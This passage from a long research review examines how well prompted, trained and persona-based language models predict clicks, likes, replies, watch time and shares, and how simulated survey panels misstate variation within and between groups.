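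More recently, Sirsat, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) to pick the winning headline from a list. It was right 35.7% of the time, worse than the 42.8% achieved by a regression on sentence embeddings. They describe their data as proprietary, but it may be the *LOLA* test set, because both contain 3,263 experiments and the dataset's name includes "lola". If it is, guessing would be right 33.0% of the time, and the trained model had learned very little.

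Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Jung and An got 83.2% of clear pairs right with an equally small model. Sirsat and colleagues report that their model named an option that wasn't on the list in about 2% of cases, and often rated clickbait highly when readers had preferred clearer headlines. A model that scores each headline separately, as the click-count model does, can't name an option that isn't on the list.

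### Question marks

The test pair mentioned earlier comes from an article about Batman. The winning headline, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree", had a click rate of 1.20%. The losing headline, which named Batman and ended with "What gives?", had a click rate of 0.27%. Opus 5.5 and the asked Qwen3-8B both picked the losing headline. This example is not evidence by itself, because Jung and An selected it from the pairs that both asked models got wrong, but question marks were the clearest difference between the asked models' choices and real clicks.

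To measure this, they gave each pair the value 1 if only headline A had a question mark, −1 if only headline B had one, and 0 otherwise, then correlated this value with which headline won. The correlation was −0.174, so headlines with a question mark tended to lose. When they asked Qwen3-8B which headline it would choose, the correlation with its choices was +0.075, so it tended to favour question marks. Asking it which headline got more clicks didn't remove this lean, as the correlation was +0.101. After training on winners, the model's answers to the original question had a correlation of −0.165, close to that of the real clicks.

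A question mark appears in 725 of the test pairs. If exactly one headline in each of those pairs had a question mark, these correlations would mean that the question headline won about 33% of the time with real visitors, while Qwen3-8B, when asked, picked it about 57% of the time.

The correlation between question marks and Opus 5.5's choices was −0.072, which is in the right direction but less than half the real penalty. Opus is right 72.1% of the time, so if its mistakes had nothing to do with question marks, the real correlation would be multiplied by 2 × 0.721 − 1, or 0.442, giving −0.077. This is close to the observed −0.072, so ordinary mistakes could explain the smaller penalty without a bias.

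Jung and An use a different standard in their main test. They add random errors to the sentence-embedding classifier until it is only as accurate as Opus. This weakened classifier would have a correlation of about −0.144, and Opus's correlation is significantly weaker. But the classifier learned from clicks to rely heavily on question marks, and a judge could be equally accurate by relying on other features. The evidence against Qwen3-8B is stronger, since random errors can weaken a correlation but can't reverse it. Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the chat version of Qwen3-8B also missed most of the penalty. On the 2,292 pairs where Jung and An tested them, their correlations were between −0.061 and +0.061, compared with −0.185 for the clicks.

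None of this shows what would happen if an editor added a question mark to a headline, because question headlines also differ from others in length, tone and how much they reveal. For this reason, Persson and colleagues, who compared question headlines with other headlines in 417 Upworthy experiments, treat their result as the effect of the question headline as a whole.

A survey of real readers counts against Jung and An's suggestion that Qwen3-8B, when asked, leans towards question headlines because people say they prefer them. According to *Readers perceive question-based headlines more negatively, study shows*, an article on Journalism.co.uk, the Engaging News Project showed headlines to 2,057 American adults, who expected to engage less with stories that had question headlines than with those that had traditional ones. People's stated views of question headlines therefore seem to match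 their clicks, while the model's answers differ from both.

Even so, asking people which headline they prefer can be a poor way to predict clicks. Ye and colleagues had university students choose the more attractive headline from pairs whose click rates differed significantly. The students chose the headline with the higher click rate 45.2% of the time in a survey of 202 students and 51.6% of the time in another of 339. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%. A model that imitated these students perfectly would have scored no better than Qwen3-8B did when asked. However, the students were not Upworthy's audience of a decade earlier, who might have described their own preferences better.

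### Missing information and the wrong training signal

A prompted model could fail because its prompt lacks necessary information, or because its training didn't teach it to connect headlines with clicks. The evidence from Upworthy's headlines favours the second explanation, because the trained and prompted models received the same kind of information about each pair, and none received any information about the individual reader.

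Jung and An also used the click records to fit a simple classifier to the internal activations of Qwen3-8B, without changing the model itself. This classifier reached 81.3%, while one fitted to the model's answers reached only 56.1%. The unchanged model thus already represented much of what separates winning headlines from losing ones, but its answers contained little of that information, and adjusting them afterwards could not recover what was missing.

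News clicks gave a different result. In the MIND records from MSN, the judge has to pick the one title in a list that a particular reader clicked. Guessing would succeed about 22% of the time. Without any information about the reader, Sonnet 5.5 was right on 28.7% of 1,000 lists, and a Qwen3-8B trained on MIND clicks was right on 31.0%. When Jung and An gave the models up to ten headlines the reader had clicked before, both improved by about nine points, to 38.1% and 40.2%.

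On 3,000 new lists, again with the reader's history, Sonnet scored 38.6% and the trained model 38.1%. The 95% interval for the trained model's advantage runs from −2.1 to +1.2 points, so a large advantage is unlikely. The history helped only when the question was about the person it described. When asked which article had the highest click rate among all readers, Sonnet was right 30.7% of the time without the history and 30.4% with it.

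The difference from Upworthy makes sense given what varies in each task. Upworthy's headlines were for the same article and were shown to random visitors, so the judge had to predict which wording would get more clicks from visitors in general. The MSN titles belonged to different articles, and someone who has clicked on five football stories will probably click on a sixth, whatever its wording. A language model can predict that from the reader's history without any training on clicks.

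Training may still help a judge predict clicks on news. The prompted model was Sonnet, a commercial model, and the trained one was the much smaller Qwen3-8B, so training may have made up for a difference in general ability. Jung and An don't report a result for Qwen3-8B prompted with the same history, which would separate the effect of training from that of general ability. Both judges missed the clicked title in more than 60% of lists.

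The phrase "the wrong training signal" may also overstate how general the fault is. A model trained on Upworthy's records learns about one publisher's audience and its editors' habits as well as about clicking in general, but some of what it learns extends to new cases. The click-rate model did not do measurably worse on question headlines when every pair with a question mark was left out of its training data.

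The age of the training data also had a limited effect. Training only on pairs from before 25 June 2013 and testing on pairs from 2015 lowered the embedding classifier's score by 3.3 points, of which 1.9 came from having less data. But these are all Upworthy headlines from a period of little more than two years. Jung and An dropped a check of transfer between platforms from the paper, so another publisher would have to test the trained model on its own experiments before relying on it.

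## Testing the judge on likes, shares, comments and watch time

Engagement judges trained on past records predict likes far better than prompted ones, much as they do with headlines. Neither kind predicts watch time much better than chance. Two recent studies of comments test whether generated replies resemble real ones, not how many replies a post will get.

### Likes on short videos

Jung and An tested predictions of likes on the MicroLens videos, which come from a Chinese short-video platform. The judge received the category and English-translated title of one video at a time and predicted whether that video was in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view. The 942 test videos were split evenly between the two quarters, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

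In a second version, the judges also read a description of what each video shows. Jung and An took four still frames from each video and told Haiku 5.5 to describe the people, objects, setting and action without commenting on quality or appeal.

| Judge | Title and category | With frame descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, asked | 60.6% | 61.7% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, trained | 66.9% | 73.9% |
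| Qwen3-8B, trained | 71.8% | 79.1% |

The descriptions improved both trained judges by about seven points, while Sonnet's gain of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. Sonnet received the same descriptions as the others, so missing information can't fully explain its low score. It apparently hadn't learned which scenes get likes on this platform, whereas the trained Qwen3-8B had learned from 3,425 labelled videos.

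However, video length alone gives 68.6%. With titles alone, the trained model gets 71.8%, only 3.2 points more (95% interval −0.3 to 6.9). The prompts don't mention length, but the trained model may have learned to infer it from the title and category. Jung and An also trained and tested on videos of matched lengths. There, length was useless (49.3%) and the trained model was 15.3 points ahead, at about 65%. Titles do seem to help predict likes beyond what length can, but less than the 71.8% suggests.

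Jung and An then preregistered another test on 200 new videos. With frame descriptions, the trained model scored 78.0% and Sonnet 58.0%, and the interval for the difference runs from 11.5 to 28.5 points. With titles alone, they scored 68.0% and 59.0%, and the interval for the difference starts at zero. These figures use Sonnet's answers from the API, where only the difference with descriptions is significant. The registered analysis used its answers from the command-line client, where both differences were significant. I therefore trust the trained model's advantage with descriptions more than its advantage with titles alone, which 200 videos are too few to settle.

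### Likes on tweets

*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) used far more data. The researchers collected 180 million tweets from company accounts and found about 1.57 million pairs in which the same account had posted two similar messages within 45 days and one had earned clearly more likes. In one task of their benchmark, PersuasionBench, a judge reads each pair in both orders and is asked to pick the tweet with more likes.

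GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 57.1% of the time, or 62.1% with ten solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4 scored 53.1% without the examples and 56.2% with them. A 13-billion-parameter model that Singh and colleagues trained on company tweets scored 80.9%. It scored 77.3% on companies absent from its training data and 78.2% on tweets from a later period. A current commercial model would probably beat GPT-4o, but Sonnet's results on short videos give little reason to expect it to close the gap of nearly 20 points between GPT-4o and the trained model.

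The model didn't need training on pairs of tweets to compare them. Singh and colleagues trained another version only to predict the likes of single tweets and to write tweets for a given number of likes, and it picked the winner 77.9% of the time. They also trained a model on the whole dataset, including the test pairs, to judge a contest between tweet-writing models. It was right on only 82.3% of the test pairs despite having trained on them, so their training method may not be able to achieve much higher accuracy with these data.

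In a harder task, the judge predicts whether a tweet's likes fall in the bottom 30%, the middle 50% or the top 20%, instead of picking the winner. GPT-4o with ten examples was right 44.3% of the time, and the best trained model 62.2%. The paper's baseline is random guessing, at 33.3%. But if the test tweets fall into the three groups in the same proportions, always answering "middle" would be right 50% of the time, more often than GPT-4o.

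These pairs are weaker evidence than Upworthy's because nobody showed the two tweets to random halves of the same audience. One tweet may have had a picture, or gone out on the day of a product launch. Singh and colleagues found no significant correlation between the time between two tweets and the difference in their likes, so steady growth in followers probably doesn't explain the difference, but one-off events still could.

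They also looked at how well professionals judge what will work. Expert marketers at a large company had spent more than $10 million on over 1,000 advertisements, and the budget for each did not correlate significantly with its impressions, clicks, cost per click or cost per purchase. This is only a rough test of the marketers' foresight, since they may have had reasons other than expected popularity to spend more on an advertisement.

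### Reactions and comments

Predicting comments could mean predicting how many a post will get, what their tone will be, or what a particular person will write. A publisher who counts comments as engagement needs to predict how many there will be.

Jung and An cite a 2026 *Scientific Reports* article by Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues, *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*. According to Jung and An, these agents did worse at predicting reactions to posts than a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The same type of classifier beat Sonnet on Upworthy headlines when Sonnet had no solved examples. For anyone who already has a few thousand labelled reactions, such a classifier is worth trying before paying for a panel of personas.

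Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Realism of LLM-powered Social Agents*, studied the mood of replies to Spanish news. They collected 5,631 items that five outlets published in January 2021, along with 58,555 reader replies from the outlets' websites or X. For each real reply, five language models each wrote a reply to the same item. The prompt gave the model a persona with a name, age, occupation, personality traits and interests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 16,567 other posts and replies and had them write replies again.

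They compared the real and generated replies in three ways. A sentiment classifier sorted each reply into negative, neutral or positive. They identified hate speech using human labels for the real replies and an automatic detector for the generated ones. They also used MAUVE, a score that compares two collections of texts by the distributions of their sentence embeddings and approaches 1 when the collections are alike.

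Among the real replies, 62.6% were negative, and 4.03% of replies in a larger set from the same source were hateful. The models produced the following:

| Model | Negative, prompted | Negative, trained | Hateful, prompted | Hateful, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 66.7% | 71.1% | 0.002% | 0.010% |
| Mistral (7B) | 41.8% | 57.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 70.8% | 73.0% | 0.010% | 0.041% |
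| Qwen3 | 27.9% | 63.5% | 0.002% | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.8% | 79.6% | 0% | 0.015% |

One prompted model's comments were negative 71% of the time, while another's were negative 3% of the time under the same articles. A forecast of a comment section's mood based on either model would therefore mostly reflect the choice of model. The prompt may have contributed, because it suggested expressing enthusiasm, curiosity, doubt and surprise, but not anger. The prompted models all had MAUVE scores between 0.007 and 0.014. Training raised the score to 0.18 for Mistral 7B and 0.14 for Qwen3, but barely changed it for the other three.

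The hate figures need some care, because the detector makes mistakes. On labelled replies it had held back for testing, it found 46% of the hateful ones, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 0.9% of the harmless ones. If it made errors at the same rates on a set with 4.03% hateful replies, it would report

0.46 × 4.03% + 0.009 × 95.97% ≈ 2.7%

On that scale, the trained Qwen3 (2.6%) almost matches real readers, and the trained Mistral 7B produces about twice as much hate. The prompted models are still far off, with at most 6 flagged replies where the detector would flag roughly 1,600 real ones. A close match after training is not very impressive, though, because Buitrago López and colleagues deliberately included hateful examples in the training data, and the amount they included may partly determine how much hate the trained models produce.

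The study took the number of replies to generate from the real data, so it can't show whether a model can predict which articles attract many comments. It also pooled the replies to all articles for the comparison, so a model could match the overall 62.6% while getting the tone of replies to individual articles wrong.

### Predicting one person's next reply

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, set a more demanding task called conditioned comment prediction. A model receives a post or news article and has to generate the reply that a particular user wrote. It may also receive up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, a biography that another model inferred from them, or both. The researchers tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on 650 users in each of three languages. The English and German users came from X, and the others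 commented on a Luxembourgish news site. The models were trained on 3,800 other users per language.

"Similar" here means three things: the generated reply shares words with the real one, has about the same length, and has a nearby sentence embedding. The last is the closest to a measure of meaning. It runs from 0, for embeddings that point in the same direction, to 2. These are the average distances for Llama 3.1 in English:

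| Information about the user | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

A trained model given no information about the user came as close to the real replies as a prompted model given both the biography and the user's earlier replies. Much of what the trained model learned was probably how people on X write in general. The prompted model with only a biography wrote replies nearly five times as long as the real ones, and adding a few of the user's earlier replies fixed this. Information about the user still helped after training, but only by about 0.02.

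Training didn't always bring the replies closer in meaning to what the person actually wrote. In German, the distance in meaning hardly changed. In Luxembourgish, the length of Llama's replies improved, from 29% too long to 10% too short, but their distance in meaning from the real ones rose from 0.579 to 0.605.

The distance is a doubtful measure of whether a predicted reaction is right. In one of the paper's examples, a user replied to a complaint about Skittles by saying they had never liked the sweets, and the prompted model's reply called somebody "a total loser in life". The distance between the two replies was 0.27. In another example, the user and the model both offered condolences to someone whose father had died, but the distance was 0.29, so the condolences scored as a slightly worse prediction than the insult. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that automatic measures can miss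 failures of tone that a human reader would notice.

The task also assumes that the user replied. Most people who see a post scroll past it, and a model that imitates repliers perfectly could still be unable to predict who will reply. Schwager and colleagues leave actions such as liking to future work.

### Watch time

Jung and An tested watch time on the matched pairs of randomly inserted videos from KuaiRand, a dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. In each pair, the user gave one video a "long view", meaning they watched it for more than about 18 seconds or to the end, and left the other sooner. The judge reads the two captions and predicts which video got the long view.

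On 1,000 pairs, Sonnet was right 53.5% of the time and a Qwen3-8B trained on viewing records was right 55.9% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On all 3,000 pairs, the trained model scored 56.2% and a sentence-embedding classifier scored 55.2%. Training might still help a little, since the intervals exclude only a lead over Sonnet of more than about six points.

The caption is part of the problem. Someone who decides within seconds whether to keep watching reacts to a face, a voice, the music or the first cut, which a caption describes poorly if at all. Jung and An didn't give the judges frame descriptions for these videos, so we don't know whether those descriptions would help here as they did for likes.

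But better information about the video might not help much. Another predictor in the comparison used no text and picked the video that earlier viewers had more often watched for a long time. It was right on 53.6% of the pairs, which was no better than predicting from the captions. The viewing record is an imperfect measure of a video's appeal, because it comes from the recommended feed, where the app had chosen the viewers, but it does reflect how people responded to the actual video.

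A likely reason is that the test concerns single viewings. Suppose that 60% of viewers would give video X a long view, 50% would give video Y one, and each viewer's two decisions are independent. The test uses only viewers who gave a long view to exactly one of the two. Of all viewers, 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% give only X a long view, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% give only Y one. X is then the right answer in 30 of every 50 pairs, so a judge that always picked the video with the higher average appeal would score 60%. If the test instead compared averages over 1,000 viewers of each video, X would almost always have the higher average, and the same judge would score close to 100%.

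The 56% on KuaiRand isn't comparable with the 87% on Upworthy headlines, because KuaiRand's pairs compare single viewings, while each Upworthy headline's click rate is averaged over thousands of visitors. A judge that does poorly on single viewings might still rank videos reasonably well by their average watch time, but KuaiRand's pairs don't test that.

The remaining variation comes from the viewer and the moment. When Sonnet also read a short profile of the user and the captions of up to ten videos that the user had recently watched for a long time, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 59.4%, clearly more than chance would produce. The smaller, trained model gained only 0.2 points from the same history. Sonnet's gain shows that the history contains useful information, so the smaller model's failure to benefit more likely comes from how Jung and An trained it. Even with the history, Sonnet was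 wrong on about four pairs in ten, and the history doesn't include the user's circumstances at the time, such as being about to get off a bus.

For written articles, the nearest equivalent of watch time is dwell time. Singh and colleagues had models sort 2,187 of a company's blog posts into low, medium and high dwell time, given ten examples from the same author. They report that their model, trained on tweets, matched or beat GPT-4 on new tasks including this one. GPT-4 seems a weak baseline, though, judging by its results on likes.

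### Why shares are harder to predict

Jung and An, Singh and colleagues, and the two studies of generated replies do not test predictions of shares. A judge that predicts likes well may not predict shares well, because a share changes who sees the post next.

A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each person who sees a post shares it with probability p, and that each share shows it to k new people. Every view then leads to R = p × k further views on average. If R is below 1, N initial views grow to

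N × (1 + R + R² + …) = N / (1 − R)

With 1,000 initial views and k = 50, a p of 1% gives R = 0.5, and the post ends up with 2,000 views and 20 shares. If p is 1.8%, R is 0.9, and the post ends up with 10,000 views and 180 shares. A judge that estimates p at 1% when it is actually 1.8% is off by only 0.8 percentage points, but its forecast of total shares is too low by a factor of nine.

Chance differences between posts grow in the same way. With p at 1%, we expect 10 shares from the first 1,000 views, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual. If the platform ranks posts higher when they do well early, the luckier post reaches more people and pulls further ahead. Readers can also see the counts and may take a high one as a sign that the post is worth reading. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor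 (2013) as evidence that early popularity affects later engagement. Two equally good posts can therefore end up with very different totals, and no judge that reads only the text could predict which will get more shares. Shares per view, measured before the counts build up, would be a fairer target.

To simulate the whole process, Peng and colleagues built an imitation of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, with 558 simulated users. They based the profiles and follower links on real Weibo users and ran each user on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The simulation started with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek and covered 24 hours in three-minute steps. Active users saw between 7 and 33 posts with their current counts of likes and reshares, and could read, like, repost or quote them.

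The simulated users behaved much as theories of social media predict. They engaged less when they had more posts to choose from, and more with posts that were already popular. In the baseline condition, each one-unit increase in log popularity multiplied the odds of engagement by about 102, enough to raise a 6% chance to 87%. Peng and colleagues didn't compare these results with how real Weibo users engaged with the same posts, and they warn against treating the results as claims about a human population.

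Such a check would be necessary because a simulation can respond to popularity believably and still make the wrong posts popular. Suppose post A goes viral in the simulation and post B goes viral on Weibo. The simulation and Weibo would both show the typical pattern of popular posts becoming more popular, but the simulation's forecast would be useless to anyone choosing between A and B.

The amount of sharing also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt gave no hint about what other users do, reposts made up less than 0.2% of actions. When it described reposting as the usual way to pass a post on, they made up between 1.6% and 5.5%. A researcher could raise the share rate at least eightfold by changing how the prompt describes normal behaviour, and only data from real users could show which description was right.

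The simulated users may not have been following the crowd. Peng and colleagues let popularity develop during each run instead of assigning it at random, to keep the feedback between counts and behaviour. But every simulated user ran on the same model, so a post that appealed to one probably appealed to many others. Such a post would collect likes early and go on collecting them even if the users ignored the counts. The statistical analysis doesn't adjust for post content, so it can't separate this shared taste from an effect of popularity. Showing simulated users the same post with different, randomly chosen counts would separate the two, though it wouldn't show whether real people respond as strongly.

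## Checking whether simulated personas help and differ as people do

A persona panel takes more work to build than a generic reader prompt, so it should either predict the audience's behaviour more accurately or show how much audience members differ. On Upworthy headlines, a panel of ten personas predicted clicks worse than a generic reader prompt. In surveys, simulated people with the same background disagree much less than real people do, while the simulated differences between backgrounds are sometimes far too large.

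### Ten personas against a generic reader

Maiorano wrote descriptions of ten American social media users, drawing on a 2013 Pew Research Center report about who reads news on which site. One is a 38-year-old working mother who checks Facebook in the evening and likes headlines about family and health. Another is a 41-year-old man who browses Reddit and is sceptical of sensational headlines. In each prompt, Maiorano gave the model one description and one headline, and asked for the probability that this exact person would click. The generic reader prompt contained the same question about "a typical U.S. social-media news reader in 2014".

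Each persona scored every headline three times, giving the panel 30 scores per headline, and the generic reader also scored every headline 30 times. The numbers need to be equal because averaging more scores removes more of the random variation in a model's answers. Comparing 30 persona scores with a single generic score would have given the panel an advantage unrelated to personas.

The comparison used the 190 Upworthy tests with a clear winner, of which 188 had complete scores for each model:

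| Measure | GPT-4.1, panel | GPT-4.1, generic | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, panel | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 rate | 42.0% | 61.7% | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| Captured lift | 0.467 | 0.654 | 0.458 | 0.591 |
| Worst headline identified | 43.1% | 52.1% | 43.4% | 47.5% |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.088 | 0.345 | 0.082 | 0.336 |

The generic reader's top-1 rate was higher than the panel's by 19.7 points for GPT-4.1 (95% interval 10.6 to 28.7) and 15.7 points for Gemini (7.1 to 24.0). This lead remained clear for both models after Maiorano removed the tests from the period of faulty randomisation. The panel's tau-b was so low that its ranking may have been no better than random. The generic reader's lead could be due to chance only in identifying the worst headline.

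Combining the personas' scores differently didn't make the panel as accurate as the generic reader. In 399 tests chosen by looser criteria, again with Gemini, guessing would have found the winner 30.4% of the time. Averaging the personas' scores found it 34.8% of the time, taking their median 39.3%, and having them vote on each pair of headlines 35.8%. The generic reader found it 49.2% of the time. The pairwise vote is the closest of these to El and Zou's method.

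Maiorano didn't separate the effects of the demographic details, the role-play and the written descriptions, so we don't know why the panel did worse. The descriptions may be the reason. At least five of the ten mention a dislike of clickbait, hype or viral formats, and Upworthy was famous for such headlines. If real visitors clicked on those headlines anyway, these descriptions would have pushed the panel towards the wrong answers. Running the same panel with only age, gender and platform would test this explanation.

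The study has other limits. Maiorano calls the comparison exploratory because the outcomes of these tests had already been examined in earlier work by the same author. It covers one panel and one wording of the question. The prompt, like that of Persson and colleagues, describes someone on social media instead of a visitor to Upworthy's site. Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate responses to marketing copy, and the raw model responses were not yet in the public repository when the paper appeared. Even so, a gap of 15 to 20 points with equal numbers of scores is good reason not to rely on any persona panel until it has beaten a generic reader.

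In Maiorano's Reddit results, by contrast, the panel did better than the generic reader. Across 600 sets of titles, each set for a single image, the panel picked the best title 40.3% of the time and the generic reader 30.2%. Its captured lift was also higher, at 0.452 against 0.333. However, gamma was close to zero for both, so neither one's ranking of the titles bore much relation to the correct order.

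The mismatch may come from how this analysis handled ties. When a judge gave several titles the same top score, the analysis picked whichever came first in the file instead of splitting the credit. If a generic reader often produced ties, its result would have depended partly on the order of the file. Maiorano also couldn't establish how the 600 sets were selected or how many scores each title received. The Reddit result is therefore weak evidence that personas help, though it is some evidence against the claim that they always hurt.

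### Personas built from real people

Maiorano invented the ten personas, but a researcher could base them on real people instead. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues gave models interviews with real Americans and had them answer the General Social Survey as those people. According to Maiorano, the simulated people matched the participants' answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey. For example, if participants repeated 80% of their answers, the model would match 68% of the answers.

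This result is much better than the headline panel's, but the two studies used different personas and tasks. An interview contains far more about a person than a two-line description does. The 85% is also for survey answers rather than clicks, and an interview may well reveal some of those answers.

A high match rate can also coexist with little knowledge of how individuals differ, because always guessing the most common answer is often right. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a megastudy of "digital twins", which are simulated versions of particular people built from rich data about them. Across 19 preregistered studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real individuals averaged only about 0.2. (Its authors, also called Peng and colleagues, are not the group that simulated Weibo.)

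Information about a real person can help an engagement judge predict that person's behaviour, as reading histories did for news clicks at MSN. A panel of invented people doesn't describe anyone whose clicks are in the data.

### Disagreement within groups and between them

Even if personas don't improve the average prediction, a researcher may want them to show how much an audience disagrees. This requires two separate checks. Variance within a group measures how much its members differ from one another, and variance between groups measures how far apart the groups' averages are. For groups G and responses Y, the two add up to the total:

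Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G])

The first term is the average variance inside the groups, and the second is the variance of the group averages.

In this invented example, equal numbers of younger and older people rate their interest in a video from 0 to 10, and two persona panels predict their ratings:

| | Younger people | Older people | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total |
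|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real audience | Half say 2, half say 8 | Half say 4, half say 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Panel A | All say 5 | All say 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Panel B | All say 3 | All say 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Both panels get the overall average right, at 6. Panel A also gets each group's average right but misses all the disagreement within the groups, so a publisher using it would not learn that half of the younger viewers strongly dislike the video. Panel B's total variance is 90% of the real figure, so it would pass a check of overall spread alone, but it gets that spread by turning a modest difference between the age groups into a very large one.

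### How much disagreement the simulations lose

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated respondents with participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025), the study found that average opinions were similar in the two groups, but the simulated respondents' opinions varied less. It also found that the relationships between people's backgrounds and their opinions differed, and some had the opposite sign.

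Li and colleagues examined disagreement within narrow groups. They divided the 2020 ANES participants into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, and gave GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models a persona for each subgroup. The models answered one question about abortion and another about unauthorised immigrants. The researchers obtained the probability each model gave to each option instead of drawing repeated answers, so the results don't depend on the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are).

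They measured each subgroup's variation ratio, the share of its members who don't hold its most common opinion. A ratio below 5% means that over 95% of the subgroup gave the same answer. On abortion, 40% of real subgroups had a ratio that low, compared with 80% for both GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. On immigration, 30% of real subgroups did, compared with nearly all of GPT-4's.

The real subgroups were also less united than these figures imply. They had about 16 participants on average, and some must have been much smaller. If each participant counts equally, the ratio in a subgroup of 20 or fewer can fall below 5% only when everyone agrees, which is always the case in a subgroup of one. With more participants per subgroup, the real 40% would probably have been lower and GPT-4's excess larger. So the two smaller Llama models, at 30% and 40% on abortion, match real disagreement less well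 than they seem to.

More recent models have the same problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* reports a test in which GPT-5.4 answered as 2,012 real participants in a Singaporean survey, given 14 demographic details about each. On 27 questions about immigration and ethics, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average only 24% of that of the human answers. For a question with exactly this ratio, the simulated answers would have only about 6% of the human variance, since variance is the square of the standard deviation.

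The average answers were often reasonable despite this. When asked to rate how justifiable the death penalty is from 1 to 10, humans averaged 4.70 and simulated people 5.39, but the standard deviations were 2.99 and 0.64. On eight questions, including those about theft, bribery and domestic violence, all the simulated people gave the same answer. The simulation did best on the question about homosexuality, where its standard deviation was 70% of the human one. The loss of variation can therefore differ greatly between questions, and a good result on one doesn't validate the panel on another.

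### When the persona matters too much

*Answering the persona, not the person* separates the two kinds of variance directly. The researchers took 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and described each one to a model using 31 facts: their country, nine details about their life, and how strongly they identified with 21 personal values. The model answered 15 other questions from the survey. A regression then estimated how much of the variation in the answers those 31 facts could predict. In the table, 1 is the variance of the real answers:

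| Source of answers | Predicted by the persona | Not predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variance is fairly close to the human figure, but it is split wrongly between and within profiles, much like Panel B's. Compared with real people, simulated people with different profiles differ about three times as much, and those with similar profiles differ less than a third as much. The paper calls this over-determination, meaning that the profile determines a simulated answer far more than it determines a real person's.

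For example, one question asked whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn. As a share of the total variance in real people's answers, the variance between personas was 0.228 for real people and about 1.22 for both models. Simulated personas therefore differed from one another more than real people did overall. The error went the other way on interest in politics, where the share was 0.208 for real people and only 0.054 for GPT-5-mini. That model answered "quite interested" 88.6% of the time, compared with 33.2% for real people. One real person in five was not at all interested, but hardly any simulated person was.

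Some of the unpredicted variation in human answers is noise, such as a participant misreading a question. But noise can't explain the whole difference. When the researchers recalculated, assuming that as much as half of the human variance was unreliable, the persona still predicted a much larger share of the variation in the models' answers than in people's.

The Singaporean simulation kept far less of the total spread than this European one. The two used different models and questions, but the contents of the personas may also matter. The Singaporean personas contained only demographic details, while the European ones included personal values that were sometimes close in meaning to the question. On the question about personal responsibility for climate change, the attribute about caring for nature accounted for 62.4% of what the persona could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers and 24.9% in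 real people's answers. Adding such details can make a panel's answers more varied, but that variety comes from the model's assumptions about what each detail implies.

Li and colleagues found that adding accurate detail to personas can even change a panel's most common answer to one that fewer real people give. When GPT-4's personas specified sex, race and education, its most common answer on abortion was that the law should always allow it, and half of the real participants agreed. When the personas also specified religion, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population, the most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Fewer than a quarter of the real participants held that view.

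### Groups that the simulation misrepresents

The errors affect some groups more than others. *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) describes two kinds: flattening, where the simulated members of a group are too alike, and misportrayal, where their answers don't resemble those of the group's real members. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that silicon sampling in Singapore was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44.

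Models can understate the differences between groups as well as exaggerate them. According to Li and colleagues, *Machine Bias* (Boelaert and colleagues, 2025) found much less variation between simulated subpopulations than between real ones. The direction of the models' errors also changed unpredictably from topic to topic, so a publisher can't measure the error on one topic and apply the same correction to the next.

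A simulated panel can also match an audience on each question but combine the answers into unrealistic people. Suppose half of an audience likes both football and cooking videos, and the other half likes neither. If half of the simulated people like only football videos and the rest like only cooking videos, the panel matches both 50% figures, but nobody in it has the tastes of a real viewer. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tests for this by comparing people's complete sets of answers.

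For each real person, they find the simulated person with the most similar answers and measure the distance between the two. They take the 95th percentile of these distances and divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours:

respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(real to simulated) / d₉₅(real to real)

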